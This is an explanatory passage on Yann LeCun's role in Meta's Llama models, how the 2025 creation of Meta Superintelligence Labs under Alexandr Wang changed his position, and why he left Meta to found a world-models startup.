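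In a post on X in late November 2025, LeCun denied having worked on any of the Llama models, according to the summary in Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025). He attributed the first model to about a dozen researchers at FAIR in Paris, and Llama 2, 3 and 4 to the GenAI unit. He said his own contribution was to push for Meta to release Llama 2 openly. Since giving up leadership of FAIR in 2018, he had worked on world models, planning, and self-supervised learning from video, in which a system learns by predicting missing parts of the video instead of from human labels.

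He had a motive to distance himself, since Llama 4 had been badly received that April. But other evidence supports his account:

- Sifted also says that FAIR's Paris lab created Llama in 2023. Meta released the first model on Friday 24 February, three days before it announced the GenAI unit, so the new unit could not have built it.
- Kahn credited Llama 2 to the GenAI team in January 2024, long before anyone had a reason to argue about who was to blame for Llama 4.
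- In the May 2025 reorganisation, Cox gave Llama to a unit that Al-Dahle led jointly with Amir Frenkel. LeCun had no part in running it.

These accounts leave a gap because none comes from the people who built the models. Fortune (2025) reported that more than half of the first Llama paper's authors left Meta within months of publishing it. LeCun did not co-author the paper.

The first Llama is the model LeCun was most closely connected to. It came from FAIR, where he was responsible for the research direction, and from the Paris office he had persuaded Facebook to open, so he deserves some indirect credit for it. But the Paris team built a language model while he was working on video and world models, which suggests that "setting the scientific agenda" gave him fairly loose control. He could argue for a long-term programme and pursue it himself, but other researchers at FAIR were free to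 try something else. He had said he managed people the same way at Bell Labs.

LeCun's role in Llama 2 was to advise on its release. Meta let anyone download the model's weights and adapt them for free. LeCun said at VivaTech that the company's leaders had debated this every week, and that he and Bosworth had argued vehemently for release. Zuckerberg eventually told them, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how."

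This is LeCun's account, given about three years later, and he was proud of the result. But he does not seem to have exaggerated his power, since he said Zuckerberg made the final decision and he shared credit for the argument with Bosworth. Heikkilä's word "insisted" makes him sound more like someone with a veto. He was on the winning side, as an influential adviser on a question outside his remit.

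He had less success with the later models. LeCun told Heikkilä that Zuckerberg put more pressure on the GenAI unit to develop and deploy AI quickly, and that communication broke down as a result. He distinguished his own group from the GenAI unit, saying "We had a lot of new ideas" while "they" chose what was "safe and proved", though Landymore wrote that the pressure fell on "LeCun's unit". LeCun thought the GenAI unit should have used his group's ideas, but he had no authority to make it do so.

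## How Meta Superintelligence Labs changed LeCun's position in 2025

LeCun kept the title of chief AI scientist through Meta's 2025 reorganisation, and in July he said publicly that his role was unchanged. This fairly described his formal duties at the time, but his manager changed that summer, and by the end of October FAIR had lost staff and some of its freedom to publish. On 19 November LeCun announced that he was leaving.

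### The creation of Meta Superintelligence Labs

The reorganisation followed the disappointing release of Llama 4 in April 2025. The Decoder later wrote that the model had flopped. In August, an analyst told Fortune (2025) that Meta's open-source models had "seemingly stalled" while those of OpenAI, xAI and Google kept improving. According to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025), Zuckerberg had grown worried that the company's existing AI efforts were not producing the breakthroughs it needed.

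Zuckerberg looked outside the company for someone to lead a new effort and hired Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old chief executive of Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI systems. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg details Meta's superintelligence plans* (2025) reports that the deal, which also gave Meta a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, cost $14.3 billion.

On 30 June, Zuckerberg told employees in a memo, published in full by Fortune (2025), that all of Meta's AI work would come under a new division led by Wang, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far surpasses people in almost every field. MSL included FAIR, the foundations and product teams, and a new lab that would develop the company's next generation of models, though Axios had reported five weeks earlier that FAIR would stay outside Cox's new AI teams. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive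 of GitHub, joined Wang to lead work on products and applied research. Goldman (2025) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org* that Wang was not a computer scientist and that Meta's many AI researchers might not welcome the choice.

Wang divided MSL into four parts in a memo of 19 August, which ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* summarised from Bloomberg's reporting. He led the first himself: TBD Lab (short for "to be determined"), a small group responsible for Meta's large language models, including Llama. FAIR was the second, and the other two handled product-focused research and technical infrastructure. The AGI unit that Cox had set up in May closed after less than three months.

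### When LeCun began reporting to Wang

Reports differ by several weeks on when Wang replaced Cox as LeCun's manager. Wagner (2025) was the earliest to name the new manager, in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*, a Bloomberg story that Fortune carried on 26 July. A person familiar with the matter told Wagner that LeCun would remain chief scientist of FAIR and report to Wang. The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang* presented the change as news in August, together with Wang's memo. In November, Fortune traced the change to the June reorganisation.

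The accounts are fairly easy to reconcile. Zuckerberg put FAIR in Wang's division on 30 June, which made Wang responsible for the lab regardless of who LeCun's formal manager was that day. By 26 July Meta had apparently decided that LeCun would report directly to Wang. The August memo set out the whole structure, and some outlets noticed the change only then.

July is therefore the best date for the change. It comes from a single unnamed source, and the wording "will report" does not make clear whether the change had already taken effect, but later reporting supports the account of the arrangement itself. LeCun did not dispute the arrangement when the Financial Times asked him about it for an interview published in January 2026.

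### Chief AI officer, chief scientist and chief AI scientist

By the end of July, three people at Meta had titles that an outsider could easily confuse.

| Title | Holder | Remit | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Alexandr Wang, from June 2025 | All of MSL, including FAIR | Not named in these reports |
| Chief scientist of MSL | Shengjia Zhao, from 25 July 2025 | Research agenda of the "new lab" | Wang |
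| Chief AI scientist | LeCun, from January 2018 | FAIR's long-term research | Wang, from about July 2025 |

Wang was Meta's first chief AI officer, an executive post. In *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs*, Shibu noted that the company also had "a separate Chief AI Scientist, Yann LeCun".

Zhao's title was closer to LeCun's. In June, Zhao had come from OpenAI, where he had worked on the original ChatGPT and on o1, the company's first reasoning model. On 25 July, Zuckerberg announced on Threads that Zhao would "set the research agenda and scientific direction for our new lab". Facebook had described LeCun's job at FAIR in almost the same words in 2018.

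Zhao's job overlapped with LeCun's only if "our new lab", Zuckerberg's phrase in July, meant all of MSL. In that case Zhao's agenda covered FAIR too, and LeCun had lost the final say over its research, the one authority his post had always given him. Zuckerberg seems more likely to have meant only the group within MSL that was building the next models, which his June memo had called "a new lab". Zhao would then have had no say over FAIR's research. Zuckerberg also wrote that Zhao had co-founded the lab and been its lead scientist "from day one", which makes sense for a new group of researchers but not for a division that had absorbed a lab founded in 2013.

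### Whether LeCun's title covered all of Meta

LeCun responded to the announcement the same day, calling himself chief scientist for FAIR. According to Briefly, he also wrote, "My role and FAIR's mission are unchanged."

People had usually described his title more broadly. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, introduces him as chief AI scientist at Meta, and an Associated Press story in Fortune in April 2025 called him "Meta's chief AI scientist". Neither limited the title to one lab, so a reader who knew only these descriptions could reasonably have thought in July that Zhao was replacing him, or that LeCun was describing his job as narrower than it had been to save face.

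LeCun's biographies differ on whether he was chief AI scientist of Meta or of FAIR, and they still differed after he left. The one printed with LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, calls him former chief AI scientist "for Meta's Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) team", much as Meta's own biography does. The World Economic Forum's biography says he was "the Chief AI Scientist of Meta" and lists his directorship of FAIR separately. If he or Meta had settled on the narrower title to make room for Zhao, the later biographies would probably agree.

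LeCun's authority is better evidence of his role than the wording of his title. In 2018, seven years before anyone had a reason to distinguish his role from Zhao's, Facebook described his authority as covering FAIR's research. His title was company-wide only in that nobody else at Meta had a similar one until Zhao's appointment. LeCun's July description of his role was accurate about his authority, though it made the title sound more modest than he and others usually had.

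### How far his role was "unchanged"

LeCun still held the same title when he announced his departure, but it was less distinctive once MSL had its own chief scientist. This seems to have bothered him more than his July post suggests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, Zhao's appointment was partly why he considered stepping down in September.

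LeCun's manager changed from Cox to Wang, which the July statement did not mention. Like Wang, Cox had been responsible for both FAIR and the teams building Llama. But Cox was a product executive, whereas Wang had a direct stake in a competing line of research because he personally led TBD Lab, which was working on the technology LeCun thought was a mistake.

LeCun seems to have kept his freedom to choose his own research. According to Futurism, when the Financial Times interviewer observed that younger colleagues had not told him what to do until Wang arrived, LeCun answered, "Alex isn't telling me what to do either," and added that you certainly don't tell a researcher like him what to do. By then he had left Meta and was openly calling Wang "young" and "inexperienced", so he had little reason to protect him. The remark is good evidence that Wang did not give LeCun orders about his work.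 It is weaker evidence about FAIR as a whole, because a manager can also influence research through budgets, hiring and rules.

The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* reported that one such rule required FAIR's work to go through an additional review before publication. Two people described the policy, and six said some members of the lab saw it as restricting a freedom they had previously had. Meta had also been pushing FAIR to contribute more to products and to spend less time sharing research that might help competitors. Open publication had been central to LeCun's plans for the lab since 2013. Two of the people said the changes bothered him so much that he mused to colleagues about resigning as chief scientist.

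The extra review was not a ban, and FAIR's researchers may have feared more than the policy required. Still, LeCun's July statement that FAIR's mission was unchanged was becoming harder to maintain. According to The Decoder, FAIR remained Meta's main research hub after the August reorganisation, but Meta expected the lab to develop ideas that the company could later use in training larger models. Wang wanted to connect all four groups closely. LeCun's statement was probably honest in July but out of date within weeks, since it came before both the memo and the reports of the new review.

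FAIR also lost staff. On 22 October, Wang announced that MSL would cut about 600 of its several thousand positions. Axios reported that the cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, but spared TBD Lab, which was still hiring. Wang said a smaller organisation would need "fewer conversations" to make a decision and would give each person more responsibility. Axios gave no separate figure for FAIR, so it is unclear whether the lab lost a larger share of its staff than the other teams.

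Meta expected most of those affected to find other jobs in the company, but R&D World reported that employees lost their internal access immediately. Their employment would end on 21 November, with 16 weeks of severance pay and two more for each year of service, according to the same report. LeCun did not manage FAIR's staff, but he needed researchers there to carry out his long-term programme.

There is less evidence about computing resources. People familiar with the matter told CNBC, in remarks that R&D World repeated, that FAIR and the product-oriented teams had been competing for these resources and that insiders considered the AI unit "bloated". This shows that computing power was scarce, and a lab doing long-term research is usually at a disadvantage in competing for it. However, the reports do not establish that LeCun's own projects received less after June than before.

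The change was probably greatest in LeCun's influence on company strategy, which he had never formally controlled. He objected that large language models could not really understand the physical world, remember, reason or plan, but MSL's leading lab was building bigger ones. He could therefore succeed at his own job and still have no part in the project Meta now considered most important.

In 2023 LeCun helped persuade Zuckerberg to release Llama 2. There is no comparable sign of his advice in the decisions of 2025, and Zuckerberg said that Zhao would be "working directly with me and Alex". The Decoder wrote in November that FAIR had lost influence to TBD Lab. In an opinion column, *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, Olson (2025) read LeCun's departure as a sign that Zuckerberg had given up looking for the next big advance in order to copy ChatGPT. She overlooks how little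 influence LeCun had already had over the product teams.

### LeCun's departure

According to SiliconANGLE, the Financial Times reported on 11 November that LeCun planned to leave Meta and start a company. He confirmed it in a Facebook post on Wednesday 19 November. He would stay until the end of the year. Fortune, writing a month later, dates the post to 18 November, but AFP (*Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun leaving for startup*, The Star, 2025) and the Associated Press (*Meta’s chief AI scientist Yann LeCun to leave Meta*, Jamaica Gleaner, 2025) both said Wednesday in their coverage at the time.

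In his post, LeCun said he was leaving to continue the research programme he called Advanced Machine Intelligence, which aimed at systems that understand the physical world, have persistent memory, and can reason and plan. He said Meta would be a partner of the new company, and Fortune later reported that Meta would not invest in it. The Decoder quoted him calling FAIR's impact "spectacular".

In the January interview with the Financial Times, as reported by The Decoder, LeCun said that staying had become "politically difficult". He described Meta's new AI recruits as "completely LLM-pilled" and suspected that many people at the company, perhaps including Wang, wanted him to stop saying publicly that language models were a dead end for reaching superintelligence. He refused, as a matter of scientific integrity. He did not claim that anyone had ordered him to keep quiet.

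Meta's account comes mostly from its memos, which are about the organisation and not LeCun. Zuckerberg and Wang wanted to reach superintelligence quickly, and the company had concluded that its older AI teams were too bureaucratic. This doesn't imply that Meta wanted LeCun gone, and its willingness to work with his startup suggests that they parted on tolerable terms. LeCun was promoting a company founded on the idea that the rest of the industry had chosen the wrong technology, so it suited him to describe his departure as a matter of scientific principle.

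The timing suggests that LeCun left in 2025 partly because of changes Meta made between June and September, when it gave Wang authority over FAIR, appointed Zhao and tightened its rules on publishing. LeCun had disagreed with Meta about language models for years and stayed, so that disagreement alone does not explain his departure. The October job cuts may have given him another reason to leave, but he was already talking about resigning in September.

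LeCun also had an alternative to Meta in AMI Labs, which had raised more than $1 billion for work on world models by April 2026, according to Brown University (2026).
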